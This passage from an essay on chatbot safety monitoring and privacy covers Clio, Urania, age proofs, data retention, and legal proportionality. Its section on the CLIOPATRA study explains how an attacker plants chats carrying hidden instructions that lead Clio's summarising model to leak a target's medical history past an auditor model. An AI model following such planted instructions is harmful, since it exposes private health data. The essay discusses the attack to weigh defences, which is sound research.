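The Imperial team worked with finished results. An attacker might do better by adding their own chats before the analysis, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). They attacked a copy of Clio they ran themselves, using 1,000 public chats and invented medical conversations.

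The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. Suppose Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 chats. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention the same age, gender and symptom, so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's chat. If it does, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include any medical history. Any private information in the description then comes from the target, who is the only real patient in the group.

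Guessing from the known details alone gave the right disease in 22% of cases. The researchers tested the attack on versions of Clio built with four families of models. They also tried a version of the attack that guessed only when a disease appeared in a matching description.

| Models running Clio | Diseases found by the strongest attack | Chats on which the cautious attack made a guess | Guesses that were right |
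|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |

The paper's main result is that an attacker can extract medical history from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision. That result comes from tests with Qwen, which Anthropic doesn't use for Clio. The attack also weakened as the data grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the cautious version of the attack succeeded on 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. That is still a serious failure for those people, because the attacker can be sure of the answer.

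When the researchers gave Clio's auditor 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, it flagged none of them and gave a perfect score to more than half. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common details. But age, gender and a few symptoms can identify one person in combination, even if each is common.

Anthropic replies that the attack is possible but impractical. It publishes a study's dates only after the study ends, and planted chats would have to be randomly sampled and pass both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that a disguised version of the attack can produce descriptions that look harmless to a reviewer.

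Sampling is probably a stronger defence than a larger minimum group size. If Anthropic sampled one chat in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of selection. A larger minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are real and unconnected, and an attacker with enough accounts can supply those members.

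### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one record can affect a published result, usually by adding random noise. A method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

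The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is near zero, the results are almost equally likely with or without a given person's chat, so they reveal almost nothing about that chat. The parameter δ (delta), which is normally tiny, allows some departure from the limit set by ε.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google Research, describes a system like Clio with this guarantee. It also groups chats by the meaning of their summaries, but chooses the centres with a noisy version of k-means. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small groups. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled chat, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes each group's description from the most common keywords alone. That model is never given a chat, so an attacker can't plant instructions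 for it to follow.

Noise affects small groups much more than large ones. With ε = 1, the noise added to a group's size is three or less about 97% of the time. This hardly matters for a group of 5,000, but it can hide whether a particular person belongs to a group of two.

Liu and colleagues tested several settings on public chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in the private summaries. The table gives the sum of the ε values for all the steps. It also shows, ignoring δ, what the guarantee means for an attacker who starts out 1% sure that a particular chat is in the data.

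| Setting in the paper | Total ε | Attacker's certainty could rise from 1% to at most | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| High privacy | 5 | 60% | 8% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 97% | 27% |
| Low privacy | 14 | over 99.99% | 46% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | over 99.99% | 72% |
| No noise | No limit | 100% | 91% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn far less. But the setting that kept most topics guarantees almost no privacy, while the strictest one cut the number of topic groups from about 3,700 to 300. Language models that compared individual summaries preferred the private ones 62–70% of the time, but someone judging a single summary can't see that other topics are missing. A new form of abuse usually starts small, so it would probably be among the first topics to disappear.

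Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, using the list of possible diseases as Urania's keywords. At ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting, 48% of the cautious attack's guesses were right with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. The figure rose to 65% at ε = 50. Although Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack, the comparison supports adding noise.

More data can make a much stricter privacy guarantee workable. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating or editing images and found about 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04. At that ε, the attacker's certainty could rise from 1% to no more than 1.04%. However, the study examined broad patterns of use and did not search for rare misuse.

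The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the limit on ε could be 4, which is 100 times as high. The guarantee protects users only from people who see the results. Google still holds the chats, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address the risks of collecting them centrally.

Differential privacy suits a provider that wants to publish how often users discuss self-harm, or whether such chats became rarer after a change to the model. It can't work as an alarm, because the guarantee that protects an innocent user's chat hides an attacker's equally well. Suppose a system with ε = 1 and δ = 0 raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time when nobody is planning an attack. Adding one attacker's chat to the data can raise the chance of an alarm to at most 0.27%.

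### Proof of age without identity

For age checks, a provider can avoid collecting most of the data. The European Union has developed an app that lets a website check whether someone is over an age limit without receiving any other information about them. EU leaders declared it "technically ready" in April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders unveil privacy-focused app to tackle age checks and online risks*.

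PPC Land reports that users set the app up once, either with a passport, an identity card, a national electronic ID or a banking app, or in person at a place such as a post office. The app then holds a digitally signed credential. If the app showed this credential to every website, the websites could use its unique signature to track the user.

The app's designers avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The app computes a proof that it holds a valid credential for someone over 18, and the website can check the proof without seeing the credential. According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, websites learn neither the user's identity nor date of birth, and nobody can use the proofs to connect visits to different services. But in April, developers were still working on zero-knowledge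 proofs for the iPhone version, Biometric Update reported.

Critics object that somebody still has to check the user's identity during setup. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, argues that this leaves valuable data for hackers at that stage. Kolas points to a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord that exposed about 70,000 identity documents, which users had submitted to appeal automated age estimates. A security consultant also claimed to have hacked a public version of the app in less than two minutes.

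The objection is right about setup, but the Discord case is a better argument against checks that send documents to a company, as OpenAI's does through Persona. In the passport demonstration that Biometric Update describes, the EU app compares the passport with a video selfie on the phone and sends nothing to an outside server. Banks and governments that confirm a user's age usually already know it. The app's security still matters, because a flaw could expose the data on the phone or let children fake their age.

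Such a proof could replace behavioural age prediction for adults who have the app. A provider would still have to decide how to treat everyone else, and a child could borrow an adult's phone. Preventing websites from linking visits also makes it harder to notice when one adult's phone is used to unlock accounts for many teenagers.

### Checks on the user's own device

The same principle could apply to chats, although judging a conversation is much harder than matching a face to a passport. Software on the phone could check a message before the user sends it. It might offer to remove the colleague's name from the 2 a.m. message, or show a crisis line number, without creating a record at the provider.

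The privacy gain from checking messages on the user's phone depends on what leaves the phone. Most chatbots run on the provider's servers, so the provider still receives every message the user sends. Checking on the phone would then add protection only if the provider stopped checking those messages itself. If the whole model ran on the phone, the provider might see nothing, but it would also lose any chance of noticing a scam network or a planned attack.

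On-device checks are best for helping users who want help, and perhaps for children whose parents control the phone. They do little to stop anyone determined to cause harm, who can switch the software off or use another device. A provider could have the phone report serious matches. All other messages would stay private, but the provider would be using people's own phones to report on them, and a false match would still expose an innocent person.

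### Shorter retention and separate storage

Providers can also limit how long they keep the data they collect. Some safety checks need very little history. Once software has compared an image with a list of known abuse images and found no match, the provider has no further safety reason to keep the image. However, a short retention limit for all data would make scam networks harder to find.

Retention limits that depend on the outcome of a review would hinder investigations less. In the earlier example, a provider holds 7.3 million flagged chats because it keeps 10,000 a day for two years. If reviewers cleared 99% of flagged chats and the provider deleted its safety copies of the cleared ones after a week, it would hold about 142,000, which is 98% fewer. It could keep anonymous counts of cleared flags to measure its error rate. But investigators could not reread a deleted chat if the same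 user later wrote something more alarming.

Separate storage can limit access to the chats that remain. Tamkin and colleagues describe keeping the raw chats Clio processes in a secure environment that only a small number of authorised staff can enter. Other employees see the aggregated groups.

A provider could extend this to its reviewers by storing flagged chats under random codes and giving a different team the list that connects codes to accounts. A reviewer could then dismiss the 2 a.m. message without learning who wrote it, unless the text revealed it. If the reviewer thought the danger was serious, a second person would have to approve linking the code to a name. The provider could also block its advertising systems from reading safety flags, so that a technical restriction enforces its promise about how the data is used.

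Separation is the only one of these privacy measures that leaves a provider fully able to act against a particular person, so it also gives the weakest protection from the provider itself. The provider can change its access rules, and a court can order it to reconnect the records.

### Which method suits which task?

| Method | Safety task it can serve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, research version | Finding new patterns of abuse and errors in classifiers | Can't identify an account |
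| Clio, enforcement version | Tracing coordinated abuse to accounts | Drops key privacy protections and can miss a lone attacker |
| Differential privacy | Measuring and publishing trends | Hides rare cases by design |
| Zero-knowledge proof of age | Keeping children out of adult services | Says nothing about distress or misuse |
| On-device checks | Warning or supporting the user | A determined person can avoid them |
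| Short retention | Checking single files or messages | Can hide patterns that develop slowly |
| Separate storage | Investigating a particular user with fewer people involved | The provider still holds the data |

Most of these methods would not help the colleague in the 2 a.m. message. If the user really intended an attack, someone would have to link the message to a name, and only the enforcement version of Clio and separate storage preserve that link. Providers therefore have a reason to keep some identifiable records for investigating threats. That reason doesn't apply to estimating age, studying trends or correcting classifiers, which they could do with much less personal data.

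## Do safety aims justify profiling users?

A provider profiles its users when it estimates their ages from behaviour or scores their chats for signs of violence. Better technology can reduce the data this takes, but the provider will sometimes still need to connect a danger to a person. It therefore needs a justification it could give to a user who has done nothing wrong. That justification has to establish four claims:

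1. Profiling prevents serious harm.
2. No less intrusive method would do.
3. The harm it prevents outweighs the privacy that users lose.
4. The provider treats the people who bear the cost fairly.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For instance, a system could save lives overall and still be unjust because its mistakes kept harming the same small group.

### How OpenAI ranks safety, privacy and freedom

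Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, repeats this ranking.

Altman gave adults' privacy more weight. He compared their chats to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, which are legally privileged, and wants similar protection for conversations with AI. But he listed exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and human reviewers might be sent threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society as a whole.

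The ranking for teenagers also affects adults, because OpenAI has to estimate every user's age to apply it. Altman conceded that asking adults for ID compromises their privacy but called this "a worthy tradeoff". He did not estimate how much harm the ID checks would prevent or how many adults they would affect.

OpenAI doesn't let parents read a linked teenager's chats, although doing so might occasionally reveal a danger. If safety always came first, even the smallest gain in teenagers' safety would justify any loss of their privacy. In practice OpenAI evidently weighs the two values, so it still has to explain how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth.

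In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, the youth-safety consultant Vaishnavi J (2025) praises OpenAI's candour but argues that safety and privacy are not always opposed. Companies that treat them as rivals can overlook measures that serve both, such as estimating age on the user's own device. J accepts that some tension is real, because a provider that collects less data may predict age less accurately and miss more children.

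Privacy can also protect a teenager, such as one who asks a chatbot for help with a violent parent. Canada's privacy commissioner published a Children's Privacy Code in October 2026 that emphasises children's own privacy rights and their growing ability to make decisions, according to the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026). The code is guidance rather than a new law.

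### Does profiling prevent serious harm?

A provider may be the only one who knows about a danger. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these people have probably told nobody else. The estimate amounts to roughly one in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, and is several times the volume of 988, the American crisis line.

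Detecting a danger does not prevent it, though. Let d be the share of dangerous users that the system detects, a the share of detected cases in which somebody acts in time, and e the share of those actions that prevent the harm. Then:

share of harm prevented = d × a × e

In the earlier example of 1,000 real threats among a billion users, the classifier and the reviewers together identified 81%. If the provider reported half of those people in time, and one report in ten prevented an attack, it would prevent about 40 attacks, or 4% of the total. That would be a great achievement, but a much smaller one than the 81% detection rate suggests. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the provider closed the account it had detected but did not warn the police.

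Providers publish counts of bans, reports and referrals, but not of how many people were safer as a result. Researchers have evaluated few of the protections they have proposed for young people.

Age inference has the same gap. Moving a 15-year-old to the teen service prevents harm only if that service treats them better. J points out that companies mostly measure safety by flags, user reports and removed content, measures they designed for exchanges between people. These would miss a lonely teenager who gets a flat refusal from a chatbot and then looks for comfort somewhere riskier. OpenAI would need to compare similar teenagers in the two services to know whether the move helped.

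Profiling may work despite the lack of outcome evidence. Suicides and attacks are so rare that even a useful system might take years to show a measurable effect, and following up individual users would require even more personal data. But a provider that asks everyone to give up some privacy should not claim that the safety benefit is as certain as the privacy loss.

### Would a less intrusive method do?

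Investigating a threat requires identifiable records, but that need does not justify every other kind of profiling. A provider should compare each system with the best alternative that is less intrusive, rather than with doing nothing.

Let H be the harm a method prevents and P the privacy it costs, in whatever common unit one is willing to use. A more intrusive method A is worth choosing over a less intrusive method B only if:

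H_A − H_B > P_A − P_B

Suppose that checking single messages prevents 80 of every 100 serious harms the provider could prevent, and that adding six months of behavioural telemetry raises this to 85. The telemetry prevents only five more harms. It might still be worth collecting, but the case for it is much weaker than if it had prevented all 85.

For a suicidal user, the alternative to profiling may be the chatbot's own reply, which can offer a crisis line without a stored score or a human reviewer. OpenAI would also need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each of the million people who show signs of suicidal intent every week. Most users in crisis will therefore depend on the chatbot's reply, whatever else the provider does.

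Making the ordinary service safer would also reduce the need to know who is a minor, but would not eliminate it. Altman wants the chatbot to help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but to refuse a teenager, and it cannot do both if it applies the same rules to everyone.

Defenders of profiling can reply that alternatives often work less well than their designers hope, and that people could die if a provider switched too early. That is a good reason to run an alternative alongside profiling for a while, but it does not justify continuing to profile users once the alternative has been shown to work.

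### Is it a loss of privacy if only a machine reads the chat?

Most messages will only ever be processed by software. If this doesn't reduce users' privacy, then the burden of monitoring falls almost entirely on the people whose chats a human reviewer opens, and profiling becomes much easier to justify.

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of access to personal information. In weak access, a system merely acquires the information, as a security camera does. In strong access, an observer perceives or understands it. The philosopher Kevin Macnish argues that only strong access affects privacy, so a recording nobody watches does not diminish anyone's privacy. Register and colleagues hold that weak access also diminishes privacy, though mainly because of what may follow from it, as when an algorithm uses personal information to refuse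 a mortgage with no human involved.

Strong access to information may not require a human observer. Register and colleagues consider the view that an observer has strong access if it understands what the information means, which AI systems may soon be able to do. They also consider the view that strong access requires conscious experience, which would make it less likely, but not impossible, for AI systems to have it.

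Providers want classifiers that grasp a user's meaning because these could spare innocent people from human review. But the better classifiers understand a chat, the less convincing it is to say that nobody has read it. A hash matcher compares two codes without understanding anything, while a reasoning model that works out whether a 2 a.m. message expresses a plan or a bad mood comes much closer to reading it.

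The practical consequences of monitoring matter more than whether a mind is reading the messages. Software that checks a message, finds nothing and keeps no result does the user very little harm. The harm is greater if the software stores a score that a person can look up years later, or if it restricts the account automatically. For example, OpenAI's age prediction can move an adult to the teen service without a human reading anything.

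### Do people hold back when they feel watched?

Otherwise harmless monitoring can still do harm if it changes what people dare to write. Researchers use the term "chilling effect" for cases where people avoid lawful topics or activities because they fear the consequences of being watched.

The best causal evidence comes from *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026), a six-week Swiss experiment with 827 internet users. The researchers contacted each person up to 19 times and decided at random each time whether to show them an account of how states or companies collect and analyse people's data. After seeing such an account, people felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online than they otherwise did.

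However, people who saw more of these accounts in total were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer. Reminders may therefore cause temporary discomfort that does not build up. Festic and colleagues also measured only how comfortable people felt, not what they did afterwards.

Studies of actual behaviour mostly concern government surveillance. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the American National Security Agency. Traffic to articles about terrorist groups and their techniques fell by nearly 30%, according to a summary, also titled *Chilling Effects* (2016), from the Citizen Lab, a research group where Penney was a fellow. Festic and colleagues also list a study that found fewer Google searches for personally sensitive terms across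 41 countries after the same leaks. But in another experiment they cite, teaching 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour.

The evidence on chatbots is thinner and mostly qualitative. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) found that some Reddit users feared developers might read their mental health chats. One pretended to be a therapist asking about a client with the same problems. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) found that people who shared an account avoided or toned down prompts that the others might see, though they worried about friends and siblings rather than the provider.

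Disguises of this kind could also make monitoring less accurate, because a classifier may miss a person in danger who poses as a therapist. *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a social media study in which some participants who knew that researchers were monitoring them posted less and expressed fewer emotions. A system that looks for distress needs those signals.

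Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to confide. The ability to delete conversations or the whole account helped most. It helped more than processing chats on the user's own device, which protects data more thoroughly but which many participants found hard to understand. But participants doubted that deletion would remove everything, including what the company had inferred about them.

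They have some reason for that doubt, because providers may keep chats flagged by safety monitoring even after users delete them. Monitoring thus weakens the control that most encourages people to confide. The study probably understates the problem, since it left out people who already avoided using chatbots for support because of privacy fears.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the chilling effect matters. Suppose monitoring makes a share c of suicidal users stop confiding in the chatbot. Let s be the chance that an ordinary conversation helps such a user, and h the chance that an alert to somebody outside helps a user who still confides. If both kinds of help are equally valuable, monitoring does more good than harm when:

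h(1 − c) > sc

If alerts help one user in 1,000 and conversations help one in 50, monitoring does more harm than good once it silences about 5% of these users. If help from an alert is worth ten times as much as help from a conversation, perhaps because it more often saves a life, the limit rises to about a third. Nobody has measured what share of users safety monitoring silences, and how often conversations help is also uncertain. Kwesi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which conversational agents produced moderate to large reductions in distress and depression, but several lawsuits allege that chatbots made suicidal users worse.

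Providers can't solve this problem by saying less about monitoring. Christakis warns that when users are unsure whether their conversations are confidential, some censor themselves and others disclose too much because of false assumptions. A clear notice may frighten a few people away, but without one the rest confide without knowing the terms.

### Who bears the cost, and is it fair?

Airport security is the fairest comparison for monitoring. Everyone puts up with a small intrusion and benefits from the screening, and letting people opt out would be pointless because the dangerous ones would do so first. For the same reason, a provider can't make threat detection depend on users' consent. It has to make up for the missing choice in other ways, starting by telling users that they are monitored.

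Airport passengers can see the scanner, but AI users may not notice that their chats are monitored. Futurism reported that when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it reviewed some users' chats and might refer them to the police, the disclosure was in the middle of a long post about mental health. Canadian regulators have also criticised how OpenAI told users that it trained models on their conversations. According to PPC Land (2026), they found a single notice at sign-up insufficient and held that OpenAI needed express consent, because the chats were sensitive and users would not reasonably expect this use. The finding concerned training, but a user who missed that notice could just as easily miss one about monitoring.

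An unfair decision does less damage if the user can get it reversed. Banned users and adults mistaken for teenagers have ways to do this, but people whose chats a reviewer read and dismissed usually don't learn that it happened.

Errors may also fall on some groups far more often than on others. In the earlier example of age inference, the system wrongly flagged 5% of 800 million adults. Suppose that a tenth of those adults are students, whose hours and topics resemble a teenager's, and that the system wrongly flags 20% of them:

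| Group | Adults | Wrongly flagged | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult students | 80 million | 16 million | 20% |
| Other adults | 720 million | 24 million | 3.3% |
| All adults | 800 million | 40 million | 5% |

The students are six times as likely to lose the adult service, a disparity that the 5% average does not show. Threat detection could produce similar disparities for crime writers, people with intrusive thoughts, or speakers of languages in which the classifier works badly.

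Even if a classifier has the same false positive and false negative rates for two groups, a flag is more likely to be wrong for the group in which real threats are rarer. A provider therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most. For police referrals, it should probably equalise the chance that an innocent person is reported, because that is the harm each group would complain of. Outsiders can't check any of this while providers publish no error rates by group.

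In the Swiss experiment, women, older people and less educated people were less comfortable communicating online overall. Festic and colleagues found no evidence that reminders of data collection affected these groups more strongly, so monitoring may add to their existing discomfort without widening the gap between them and other users.

### Interests, values and purposes

Applying contextual integrity leads to a similar judgement through different reasoning. Age prediction and threat detection both depart from familiar norms, so the analyst has to ask, as Nissenbaum's second step requires, whether the departure is worth making.

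The analyst begins with the interests of the people affected. The user who wrote at 2 a.m. has an interest in being able to vent without consequences. The colleague's interest in staying alive is far more important but probably not at stake. Millions of other users have a small interest in not being checked. The provider has a real interest in avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, but it shouldn't count that as safety when weighing it against users' privacy.

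The wider values that privacy serves complicate this comparison. Register and colleagues list eight, including autonomy, self-expression, relationships and security from harm by institutions. Autonomy here means control over important parts of one's own life. Users lose some of it when a company secretly judges them, but victims of violence lose much more. Self-expression counts more clearly against profiling. People use chatbots to try out thoughts they haven't settled on, and a system that treats each tentative thought as evidence makes this riskier for everyone, including the many who would have changed their minds.

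The analyst then considers the purposes of the context, which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would leave out. The purpose of seeking emotional support is to get help. Offering a crisis line serves that purpose, while referring the person to the police may defeat it, even if both responses follow from the same inference. When someone asks for tutoring, fitting the answer to their age helps them learn, but scoring them for violent intent does not. A provider that applies one monitoring rule to everything in the chat window ignores these differences.

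Critics object that the theory favours old norms. Gajavalli and colleagues cite the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's complaint that the theory's "inherent conservatism" can justify harmful technologies that follow established practice. Advertisers have profiled people for so long that their tracking might pass as normal. The same bias could also count against a system that saves lives merely because it is new.

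The second step can correct both errors. Even if it can always overrule the first step, existing norms are still useful, mainly for deciding who has to prove the case. When nobody knows whether a system prevents harm, a presumption in favour of existing norms puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to change them, which also has the data. For chatbots, this presumption is strongest where people bring a norm with them, such as the expectation that someone they confide in won't keep a file on them.

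### Necessity and proportionality in law

Privacy laws in Europe and Canada require companies to justify profiling in much the same way. The table compares three provisions of the GDPR with Canada's federal test.

| Legal test | What the company must show | Where safety profiling is most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests (GDPR, Article 6) | A legitimate interest, a need for the data to pursue it, and no overriding interests or rights of the person, especially a child | Using months of records when less would do |
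| Sensitive data (GDPR, Article 9) | A specific exception, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Inferring suicidal intent, which is information about health |
| Automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | For decisions with serious effects, real human involvement, or else consent, a contract or a law that permits automation | Automatic bans and restrictions |
| Appropriate purpose (Canada, section 5(3)) | A purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances | Showing that the profiling is effective |

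Preventing violence is a legitimate interest, so in Europe the argument will usually be about whether profiling is necessary for that purpose and whether users' rights outweigh it. Users can also object under Article 21 of the GDPR, and the company must then stop profiling them unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The GDPR allows a company to use health data to protect somebody's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Most adults who write to a chatbot about suicide can consent, so a provider that scores them for suicidal intent would probably need their explicit consent or a law that authorises it. The GDPR does not list violent intent as sensitive data, though a chat about it may well reveal something that is listed, such as an illness or a political opinion. A company may therefore need a stronger legal basis to infer that someone is suicidal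 than to infer that they are planning a murder.

Human review helps a company under Article 22 only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a decision may still count as automated if the reviewer approves nearly every flag. Moving an adult to the teen service is probably too minor for the article to apply in most cases, but it might apply when someone loses an account they need for work.

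In May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators applied Canada's test to chatbots. Their *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) examined how OpenAI had trained the early models behind ChatGPT. The regulators considered how sensitive the information was, whether OpenAI had a legitimate need for it, whether using it was effective, whether less invasive means existed at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefit.

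The regulators concluded that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information from public websites and licensed datasets. They found its use of ChatGPT conversations for training proportionate, partly because it had detached them from accounts, filtered out some identifiers, used only a small subset and let account holders opt out. Proportionality did not excuse the lack of valid consent, which the regulators treated as a separate question.

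OpenAI argued that there was no less intrusive way to build such capable models. The regulators rejected this because the company had since developed a tool that masks personal details before training. They took the tool as evidence that OpenAI could have used less invasive means earlier with enough forethought. A company could fairly object that this judges it in hindsight. Still, a provider that introduces a more private way to detect threats should expect regulators to ask why it didn't do so sooner.

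The regulators' finding that training on conversations was proportionate does little to justify safety profiling. A system that looks for attackers lacks most of the safeguards behind that finding, because it covers everyone's chats, keeps the link to the account and allows no opt-out. However, preventing a killing is a much stronger need than improving a chatbot's answers. The regulators also strongly encouraged OpenAI to have robust measures against inappropriate uses of ChatGPT, which would be hard to do without some monitoring. In Quebec, the provider has to prove that its purpose is serious and the collection necessary, so a lack of evidence about outcomes would count against it.

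### Three cases

The justification is much stronger for some systems than for others.

| | Matching known abuse images | Inferring age | Inferring suicidal or violent intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it prevent harm? | Plausibly, by stopping the spread of an image and sometimes leading police to an abuser | Only if the teen service is safer | Unknown, and dependent on the response |
| Would less intrusion do? | Probably not | Often, once device signals or private proofs of age are available | Often for suicide, rarely for a planned attack |
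| What do innocent users lose? | Almost nothing | Some privacy, and more if the model uses topics | The most, since software interprets their thoughts |
| Are errors fair and fixable? | Errors are few, and a reviewer can check them | Adults can correct them, but may need to show ID | People cleared by a reviewer rarely find out |

Safety aims easily justify matching known abuse images, which barely counts as profiling. The provider has to protect the list of images, since the same tool could search for political posters if somebody added them. This risk is a reason for outside control over what goes on the list, but only a weak reason to stop matching.

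Inferring age is harder to defend. OpenAI can reasonably do it while few users have a better way to show their age. But analysing what people talk about already seems unjustified if log-in times and account history work nearly as well.

Suicidal intent should be treated separately from violent intent because the person in danger is the user, whose wishes therefore deserve more weight. The chatbot can respond at once and offer to contact someone the user has chosen. A long-term suicide risk score for every user would be much more intrusive and could deter the people it is meant to protect from speaking openly, and there is no published evidence that such scoring saves lives.

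A potential victim of violence can't consent to the risk, and a supportive reply to the user may not be enough to protect them. This justifies checking messages for threats and letting a trained reviewer read the ones that look serious, but not keeping a permanent threat score on every user in case it becomes useful. If a user sends an angry message about a colleague at 2 a.m., the provider may check it, and a reviewer may read enough of the conversation to decide whether the colleague is in danger. If not, the provider should delete the flag and leave the user free to express anger about work in later conversations.
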